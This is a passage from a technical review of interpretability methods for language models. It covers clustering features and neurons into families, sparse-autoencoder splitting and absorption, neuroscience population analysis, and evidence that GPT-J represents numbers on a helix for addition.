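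Because automatic annotation takes little work, it can also be used to search for mechanisms nobody has thought to look for. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 incomplete passages from Wikipedia, used another language model to select ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has groups related to rivers, although the passage mentions no water. When the researchers let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been preparing to name a river.

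### Readable groups that miss the arithmetic

For about 200 additions, the same method produced 1,885 groups, whose names a language model classified. About 65% of the names referred to tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and 29% referred to a number that the model doing the addition was about to produce. Only 12 groups, less than 1%, had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. None of the example graphs in the paper has a group for carrying, approximate size or a lookup step like the one for 6 + 9 in Haiku.

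The useful information is probably lost before the grouping begins. The descriptions come from ordinary texts, where number features are active on years, prices and dates. Two of the resulting groups were named "year digits" and "digits and currency". Ameisen and colleagues similarly mislabelled Haiku's addition features until they drew complete operand plots. GPT-5 mini also isn't given a feature's layer, token position or connections, so it can't distinguish an intermediate step from the result unless their descriptions differ.

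Gemma itself may explain some of the gap. It writes numbers one digit at a time, so after "60+90=" it has to predict only the 1 of 150. A path that computes the last digit, like the one in Haiku, may not matter at that point. The study does not check whether Gemma has such a path.

Despite their uninformative names, the groups for addition scored 87% on the description test and 70% on the text test. A language model can easily pick out the features that respond to the digit 4 without knowing what they contribute to the sum. A high readability score means only that the members share something a description can express. They may still do different jobs in the model, the label may not describe what they do, and the graph may be missing steps.

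### What each method treats as similar

| | ADAG | Probe prompting | Language-model annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units are similar when | the same tokens drive them and they affect the same answers in the same way | they have the same role in the probes and get the same name | their descriptions express the same idea |
| The number of groups depends on | the researcher's choice of $k$ | the thresholds and the number of different names | the language model and its instructions |
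| Units left ungrouped | none of the neurons in the graph | features with an unclear or unstable role | features that seem irrelevant to the prompt |
| Main causal test | removing or doubling a cluster | replacing one answer with another | removing or doubling the intermediate group |

These definitions can group the same units differently. A feature for "Texas" and a feature that promotes the word "Texas" have similar descriptions, but probe prompting separates them by role, and GPT-5 mini separates them because its instructions require it. ADAG has no such rule, so it can put them in one cluster if "Dallas" drives both and both promote the same answers.

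ADAG's choice of $k$ also affects its clusters. With 256 clusters for addition, four have the label "not[correct sums]", meaning they suppress correct answers. Either the method split one role into four clusters, or the four differ in a way the label doesn't capture. The silhouette scores don't show which is true, and neither does removing the clusters, because the answer stays the same whichever of the four is removed.

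ADAG's averaging can also hide differences between neurons involved in addition. Suppose one neuron responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and another responds to every sum that ends in 5. On 36 + 59, the two look alike because the same operands drive both and both promote answers ending in 5. On 37 + 58, only the second is active, which would distinguish them, but ADAG leaves this prompt out of the comparison because the first neuron isn't in its graph. Even with data from all 10,000 sums, ADAG could therefore put the lookup step and its result in the same cluster.

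## Clustering features into families

A supernode groups features for one prompt. A feature family is a group that holds across many prompts, such as the features for saying "during" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can find families in several ways, and the families are usually easy to label. There is much less evidence that two dictionaries for the same model contain the same families, or that members of a family have the same effect on the output.

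### How one concept becomes several features

The narrow "during" features result from feature splitting, which increases as dictionaries grow. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 example in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler case in Gemma-2 2B, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with a capital "L".

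Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates on them instead. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes the result as a feature for "B except A", such as mammals except pigs.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B that responds to most tokens starting with "s" but not to "short". A separate feature for the word "short" supplies the missing first-letter information. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's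 first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such gaps. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, both of length 1. The word "short" needs both:

$$p + c = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that writes the combined direction would have an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both options rebuild the vector perfectly, so the penalty favours the combined feature.

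Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only with another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

### Comparing directions

Features can be grouped into families without using any text, by comparing the vectors they write, called their decoder directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of features, linked the pairs above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, the method ADAG applies to neurons.

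Linking can put very different features in one cluster. If seven feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, and the directions furthest apart have a similarity of −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 links each direction to its neighbours, so all seven end up in one cluster. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the model uses the circle as a whole.

Encoder directions, which determine what features respond to, are a poor basis for clustering features into families. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows mathematically that training tends to make a specific feature's encoder direction nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of its general parent, so comparing the two would make a true parent and child look unrelated.

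Defining similarity differently can produce different families. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) took a set of GPT-2 Small features and drew a small graph for each one, showing which tokens occur together near its strong activations. They then clustered similar graphs, which produced groups for punctuation, scripts and code templates that clustering by decoder direction missed. They present the method as a proof of concept, and they used synthetic texts.

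### Networks of features that are active together

Co-activation methods start from a record of which features are active in which texts. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2 2B and recorded the activity of about 16,000 features in layer 12. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. From the counts they calculated the phi coefficient for each pair,

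$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet1}\,n_{\bullet0}}}$$

and divided the features into groups by spectral clustering. Here $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $n_{10}$ the number in which only the first is, and so on. A dot means that the other feature can be in either state.

The choice of formula matters most when one feature is much rarer than the other. Suppose a general feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and a specific one is active in only 10 blocks, all of them among those 100. Phi is 0.30. The Jaccard similarity, which is the share of blocks with either feature that have both, is only 0.1. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of blocks with both features by the count of the rarer one, is 1, the highest possible value.

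When Li and colleagues clustered features into two groups by co-activation, one group covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. The co-activation groups matched groups based on decoder directions, with agreement 954 standard deviations above chance. This rules out coincidence, but the match may still be weak, because with thousands of features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. Two groups are also far too few to explain how a model produces an answer.

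*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that gives much smaller groups. It scores each pair of features by normalized mutual information,

$$\widehat{MI}(g,h)=\frac{MI(g,h)}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

where $MI$ measures how much knowing whether one feature is active helps to predict the other, and $H_g$ and $H_h$ measure how unpredictable each feature is by itself. The method keeps the top 1% of pairs as links and runs the Leiden algorithm, which looks for communities with many internal links. After dropping communities with fewer than four features, it had 814.

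Mutual information is also high when one feature tends to be inactive while the other is active, so linked features are not necessarily active together. *ISBC* (2026), which applies a similar method to binary codes for text embeddings, records the sign of each relationship and leaves negative links out of the clustering. Its results also depend on the resolution, a setting that controls how finely the codes are divided. Raising the resolution from one to eight increased the number of groups from 13 to 24, counting single codes as groups.

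In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026), Deng and Jin used tools from neuroscience to study co-activation networks. They recorded the activity of 16,384 transcoder features per layer in two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B, on a million tokens. Both networks had distinct communities, a few hub features with very many links, and short paths between most features. Deng and Jin found similar values for these properties in the cortex, and could interpret the hubs and communities.

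That resemblance is weak evidence about function, since social networks also have communities, hubs and short paths. Some of the units may also correspond to neurons the model already has. In transcoders for Gemma 3 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski matched between 27% and 52% of active features to single neurons, depending on the transcoder and layer depth.

Co-activation can also miss the families that splitting and absorption create. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the features that come from splitting as barely overlapping. The features for "l" and "L" are never needed on the same token, and the "starts with S" feature is inactive exactly when the "short" feature is active. Counting co-activation over 256 tokens avoids this problem, but it tends to group features by the kind of document they occur in rather than by what they do.

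### General parents and specific children

Co-activation can also provide a hierarchy. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, defined a family as a general parent feature with several more specific children. They worked with embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, for about 420,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. Their procedure has five steps:

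1. Count how often each pair of features is active on the same abstract, divide by how often one of them is active, and drop links below 0.1.
2. Keep a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features by their strongest links without forming loops.
3. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one.
4. Start at each feature with no incoming link and collect everything below it as a family.
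5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, then discard families that are nearly the same as another.

The families typically had five to seven members. GPT-4o wrote a description of each family and predicted from it which abstracts would activate the members, with median F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.86. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

The hierarchy was clear in astronomy, where a child feature was active with its parent 7 to 12 times as often as with another child, compared with 1.2 to 3.5 times in computer science. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for clear interpretation, so a summary limited to these families would leave out most of the dictionary.

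A tree also allows each child only one parent at a time. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a feature with three parents. Each parent is active in most of the cases where the child is, but also in many others. For one parent, only 4.5% of its activations coincide with the child's. All three are active together in over 90% of the child's cases, and the combination identifies those cases far more precisely than any one parent does. A tree that kept only the strongest link would lose this combination. The repeated rounds used by O'Neill and colleagues can recover some overlapping families, but they don't represent a child as a combination of parents.

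### Dictionaries of dictionaries

Leask and colleagues allowed for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Given 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary, the meta-SAE learned a smaller set of 2,304 more basic directions and rebuilt each original direction from about four of them. A family consists of the features that share a basic direction, so a feature can be in several families. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, belongs to families for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital "E".

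In a test of the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy, because the wrong options were random features. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes the original features.

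Leask and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether a large enough sparse autoencoder dictionary would contain the model's true basic concepts, as many researchers had hoped. They call such units canonical and require them to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). The Einstein feature is evidence that dictionary features aren't atomic. Sparsity is one reason, as it was for absorption. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. In a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one.

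Leask and colleagues also tested whether a smaller GPT-2 dictionary was complete by adding features from a larger one. Features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information it lacked. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Most other features overlapped with existing ones and made the reconstructions worse unless the researchers removed the old versions. Some were close to several old features, which simple splitting would not produce.

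These results are strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the definitive list. They don't show that the model computes with the parts, because the meta-SAE analyses only the directions. Someone must also choose the meta-SAE's size, and a larger one might divide "scientist" further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

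### Learning general and specific features together

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has levels of detail built into its training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) places several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest might consist of the first 1,000 features, the next of the first 4,000, and so on. Training adds up their reconstruction errors:

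$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. Training on all of these reconstructions discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features and "short" is not. If "starts with S" doesn't fire on the word "short", the smallest dictionary has no "short" feature to compensate. In a simulation where specific features always occurred with their parents, a standard autoencoder showed absorption, but the Matryoshka version avoided it.

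The order of the features in a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder indicates how general each one is, but it doesn't link specific features to the general ones they fall under, so a researcher still has to group them into families. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nesting also doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same features.

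### When a family is a circle

Some families may be fragments of a single multidimensional object. Engels and colleagues clustered the features of GPT-2 and plotted the part of the model's activations that each cluster reconstructs. In one cluster's plot, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other clusters' plots showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

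Two features would be enough to specify any position in a plane, but usually both would have to be active, so the sparsity penalty favours many features that each cover a small part of the circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found signs of the same redundancy more widely. In clusters of more than three features, the typical ratio of features to the dimensions needed to capture most of their variation was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B.

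Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on approximate versions of these conditions, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They had already found the circles by eye. Most of the other high-scoring clusters had no obvious interpretation.

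They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They moved its internal position for the starting day to another point on the circle, replaced the rest of that activation with its average, and compared the logits of the original and intended answers. With the plane found by clustering, the intended answer's logit was higher by 2.01 on average. With a plane fitted directly to the task, the difference was 2.58. Two layers earlier, the clustered plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the plane fitted to the later layer had almost no effect.

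This is some of the best causal evidence for any feature family, because the researchers found the group without using the task and then used it to produce particular wrong answers. But a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 has one too, but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

### Agreement between dictionaries

Even two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can contain different features if their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder directions. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. For a smaller dictionary on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared,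 and this percentage fell as the dictionary grew.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its counterpart in the other dictionary was nearly unrelated to it. A feature with a clear label may therefore not reappear in another dictionary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement than in Llama in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The smaller dictionaries may explain part of the difference from Llama, but the model and the type of activations also differed.

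Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. So the dictionary may have a dependable core of stable features, even though it isn't unique as a whole.

The unstable features as a set also covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different axes, so a family that covers the plane could be stable even though its members are not. However, the region Gerasimov and colleagues measured has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space's dimension. Finding such a large region again in another run is much easier than finding the same small families.

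A stricter test would form families separately in each dictionary and compare them. *ISBC* came closer by clustering codes from five embedding models in one graph. Of the 11 communities it found, 10 included codes from all five models. But the graph already linked the models, so separate clusterings might agree less.

### Do the members act alike?

O'Neill and colleagues tested their families in a search engine for scientific papers. They raised or lowered all the features in a family at once in the embedding of a search query, then asked a language model to identify from the new results which of five topics had changed. The model did about as well as when they changed a single feature. Lowering a family worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but raising one did not, perhaps because strengthening a general topic doesn't require strengthening every specialized feature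 under it. Because they changed all the features together, the experiment can't show whether each has the same effect alone.

Groups formed by effect have an advantage over groups formed by co-activation. Shilov and colleagues, for example, test whether each of their neuron groups is necessary and sufficient for its layer's contribution. The algorithm that finds co-activation communities includes no such test, so one feature in a community might promote an answer that another suppresses.

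The positions on the weekday circle belong to one family but should have different effects, because otherwise the model could not tell Monday from Thursday. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The label "weekdays" correctly describes the family, but predicting the answer also requires knowing the position on the circle.

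## Describing the whole population instead of sorting its units

The weekday circle in Mistral 7B summarizes the model's activity with a single angle, without sorting any units. Neuroscientists have long described brains this way, treating the joint activity of many cells as one object. In 2025, two researchers applied the approach to addition and found that GPT-J, one of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues had identified heuristics, represents numbers as points on a helix.

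### The population doctrine

Neurophysiologists traditionally recorded one neuron at a time and plotted its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate changes with a stimulus or a movement. Many now hold the population doctrine, the view that computation happens at the level of the population rather than the neuron. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) traces the idea back to the 1940s, and *Towards the neural population doctrine* (Saxena and Cunningham, 2019) defends it with evidence from brains and artificial networks. Barack and Krakauer call the single-neuron view Sherringtonian, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, and the population view Hopfieldian, after the physicist John Hopfield. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that, on the Hopfieldian view, the brain's state moves through a space with far fewer dimensions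 than there are neurons, and each neuron gives only a partial view of that movement.

The state space of a population has one axis for each neuron. If three neurons fire 5, 20 and 12 times per second, the population is at the point (5, 20, 12). As the rates change, the point traces a path. Tuning curves determine the shapes that appear in this space. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* gives the example of visual neurons that each respond most to lines at a certain angle. Their responses to all angles form a ring, because turning a line far enough brings it back to where it began.

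Population methods also suit neurons that are hard to understand alone. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes neurons in higher brain areas whose firing depends on nonlinear combinations of variables, a property known as mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares these neurons to polysemantic ones in artificial networks. Interpretability researchers usually see such neurons as an obstacle, but neuroscientists have found that they make a population more flexible. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 when condition A holds and 0 otherwise, and a second neuron does the same for condition B. No weighted sum of the two can detect that exactly one condition holds. If a third neuron has an activation of 1 only when both hold, the sum A + B − 2(A and B) is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise.

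### Finding the directions that matter

Neurons tend to vary together, so a population usually visits only a small part of its state space. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for that part. It subtracts each neuron's average, calculates the covariance matrix $C$, which records how every pair of neurons varies together, and factorizes it:

$$C = Q\Lambda Q^{T}$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ gives the variance along each. The first principal component is the direction in which the states vary most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In Ebitz and Hayden's example with three neurons, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance and the first two together account for 93%, so a two-dimensional plot of the data loses only 7% of the variance.

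A direction with high variance may mean little for the task, since the leading component often tracks only how far a trial has progressed. Demixed PCA divides the activity into parts before it looks for directions. Let $\bar r$ be a neuron's overall average, $\bar r(t)$ its average at time $t$, and $\bar r(t,s)$ its average at time $t$ for stimulus $s$. Two of the parts are

$$X_t = \bar r(t) - \bar r \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_{t,s} = \bar r(t,s) - \bar r(t).$$

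Demixed PCA splits population activity into a part common to all trials and a part that depends on the stimulus, then finds directions for each part separately. Bayones and colleagues describe its use on recordings from monkeys that compared two patterns of vibration. Information about the first pattern lay in two nearly perpendicular subspaces, one persistent and one temporary. Ordinary PCA always makes its directions perpendicular. Demixed PCA doesn't force this on the subspaces for different variables, so a near-right angle between those subspaces is a finding about the data.

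A subspace is flat, but the states that a population occupies may form a curve or a ring within it. Such a shape is generally called a manifold, but Bayones and colleagues use the word only for shapes that reappear across sessions or animals, have a structure that a flat projection misses, and have been shown to constrain the activity.

Representational similarity analysis uses distances rather than directions. It measures the distance between the population's states for every pair of conditions and puts these distances in a table. Researchers can then compare two brains, or a brain and a network, by comparing their tables, even if no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other.

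### Real types or a continuum

These methods describe the states well but reveal little about whether the neurons come in types. Suppose one neuron's activation $x$ tracks the size of a sum and another's activation $y$ tracks its last digit. If we replace them with two neurons whose activations are $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, every distance between two states stays the same, and so do the similarity table and the variances of the principal components. But both new neurons respond to both properties, whereas each original neuron responded to only one.

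To find out whether types exist, researchers have to compare the neurons with one another. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed a test for this, which measures the angles between neurons with the most similar responses:

1. Write each neuron's responses as a vector, and use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions.
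2. Find the few neurons whose vectors point in the most similar directions, and average the angles to them.
3. Do the same for an artificial population whose vectors point in random directions.
4. Compare the medians of the two sets of angles.

The result is an index:

$$\text{PAIRS} = \frac{\tilde\theta_{\text{random}} - \tilde\theta_{\text{data}}}{\tilde\theta_{\text{random}}}$$

If neurons form tight clusters, each has very close neighbours and the index is well above zero. For example, if the random population has a median angle of 40° and the real one has a median of 12°, the index is 0.7. An index near zero means that the neurons are no more clustered than expected by chance.

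Raposo and colleagues applied the test to the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sights and sounds, and found no evidence that the neurons fell into categories. The population also used different dimensions while the rats were deciding than while they were moving. The researchers concluded that one network can serve several purposes if other areas read it in different ways.

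Results differ in other brain areas. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, studied 1,008 neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices. The neurons formed distinct groups, which encoded the value of an offer, the chosen juice or the chosen value. The nearest-neighbour index was 0.67 to 0.70.

Onken and colleagues also showed how a researcher can find types that don't exist. An earlier method took two candidate variables and calculated how much better one explained each neuron than the other did. If few neurons fell in the middle, this was supposed to show that the variables belonged to different types. Onken and colleagues simulated a compact cluster of neurons and a long, banana-shaped one with no internal division. They chose one variable for the compact cluster and one for each tip of the banana. Neurons in the middle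 of the banana were closer to the compact cluster's variable than to either tip, so they dropped out of the comparison between the tips, leaving a gap that looked like a boundary between two types.

The same problem can affect any sorting that starts from a list of rules, including the labels for arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B. The 91% match rate shows that most neurons lie near some rule on the list, but not that they cluster around those rules with empty space in between. Onken and colleagues avoid the problem by clustering the neurons before looking for variables that match the clusters.

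Whether a network's units fall into types may depend on what the network has to do. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one artificial recurrent network on 20 laboratory tasks and found clusters of units that specialized in different operations. Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) found that such networks could learn various tasks without any types, but needed several subpopulations when the same input called for different responses in different contexts. A language model constantly has to treat the same token differently in different contexts, so these results suggest that it may have at least some types.

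A population signal can also hide which types of neuron it comes from. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* reports simultaneous recordings from hundreds of neurons in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. A weighted sum over the population tracked the evidence as it built up towards a decision. However, the sum relied on a small subset of neurons that respond to the locations of the choice targets, and a different subset seemed to supply the evidence from moment to moment.

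### Oscillations that are not there

PCA can produce patterns that no neuron has. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a demonstration by Maxwell Shinn in which many signals each contain one smooth bump at a different time. The principal components of these signals oscillate, even though none of the signals does.

The correlation between two moments in such data depends mainly on how far apart they are, so the directions of greatest variance are approximately sine and cosine waves. Plotting one wave against another gives a loop, which a researcher could mistake for a cycle in the brain. Dyer and Kording also note that jPCA, a method that looks for rotation, can find it in data that contain none.

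This is a serious concern for a claim that a language model places numbers on circles. Numbers have a natural order, and nearby numbers have similar meanings, so their activations change smoothly from one number to the next. The claim therefore needs evidence beyond a plot, such as a control with the numbers in random order or an intervention that changes the model's answer.

### Numbers on a helix

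Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with plots and then used interventions to test what the plots suggested. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which they examined most closely, gets 80.5% of these sums right.

They first ran GPT-J on single numbers and used a Fourier transform, which measures how much of a pattern repeats at each period. The activations had strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component for the numbers from 0 to 99 was nearly a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two findings in one formula:

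$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for the number $a$, the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix of fitted coefficients. With a single period, the formula describes a helix: as $a$ grows, the point goes round a circle while advancing along a line. With four periods, it goes round four circles at different speeds while advancing along the same line. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the one with period 2 shows whether $a$ is even or odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark added the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

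To fit the helix at a given layer, they used PCA to reduce the activations to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to predict those 100 values from the nine entries of $B(a)$, and converted the result back to the full residual stream.

The main test was a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a+b$ rose. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, or only its first nine principal components. They repeated the experiment on other tasks. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each method.

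| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix restored about 86% of the effect of the real activation, while nine principal components restored about 73%. This is strong evidence for the helix, because its form is fixed while PCA can use any nine directions. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones the model uses most for addition.

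The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication and solving $x - a = 0$, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out. This information matters even when no calculation is needed, since solving $x - a = 0$ only requires repeating $a$.

The controls address the concern about artefacts. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. One fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that token. The Fourier peak at period 2 might still be an artefact, because it appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361. However, the patching and neuron experiments gave separate evidence that GPT-J uses this period.

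### Two ways to add on a circle

The helix describes how GPT-J represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also proposed a method by which it adds them, called the Clock, which comes from small networks trained on modular addition. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. A network doesn't store angles directly, but it can work with their cosines and sines:

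$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

The sine of the sum has a similar formula. Both formulas require the network to multiply a value for the first number by a value for the second.

The other algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found in small networks is called the Pizza, and it starts by adding the two positions instead of multiplying them. The sum points towards the midpoint between the two numbers:

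$$\cos x + \cos y = 2\cos\frac{x-y}{2}\,\cos\frac{x+y}{2}$$

On a clock, 9 + 5 equals 2, and the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. 1 + 1 also equals 2, but its midpoint is at 1, on the opposite side of the clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint of 10 and 4, however, is the centre of the clock, which lies on every such line and so doesn't identify the answer. The network needs several circles with different frequencies to handle pairs like this.

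According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Yip and colleagues later worked out the rest of the calculation. The MLP approximates an integral that doubles the midpoint's angle. Doubling sends both 1 and 7 to 2, so the Pizza also puts the sum in the correct place on the circle.

In GPT-J, the proposed procedure for $a+b$ has four stages:

1. GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
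3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

For 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 216° and 324° on the circle with period 10. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of all numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. The straight part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195. As in Haiku's pathways for the same sum, no step carries a 1.

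The evidence for the helix of $a+b$ at the last token is good. With only nine parameters, it fits the activations there better than 27 principal components do at some layers. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 match it more and more closely. Later MLPs affect the logits more directly, as expected if they turn the helix into an answer. The attention heads also fit the account. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 mainly carry the helices for $a$ and $b$, five write the helix for $a+b$ to the logits, and four do some of both.

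However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities like the one above, but they did not find the multiplication in the network. A helix for $a+b$ doesn't show that GPT-J uses these identities, because doubling a midpoint's angle would produce the same circles. The experiments give much stronger evidence for the stages before and after the combination than for calling the method "Clock".

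The account is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B. Its representation of $a$ fits a helix well, but the helix for $a+b$ has less effect at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated neurons allow other algorithms, but they did not investigate further. The cosine identity needs the kind of multiplication that gated neurons perform, so it isn't obvious why gating would make a model less likely to use the Clock.

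### Circles that the calculation does not use

Later work on Llama found a periodic mechanism for addition, but also a circle that the model does not use in the calculation. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 at the last token in layer 18 and gets 14, which later layers convert to February. It also represents months as a circle at the token for the month, and could in principle find the answer by moving six steps around it, but it does not. The researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

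This is consistent with the weekday experiments in Mistral, because moving the starting day around its circle changes one of the numbers being added, however the model adds them.

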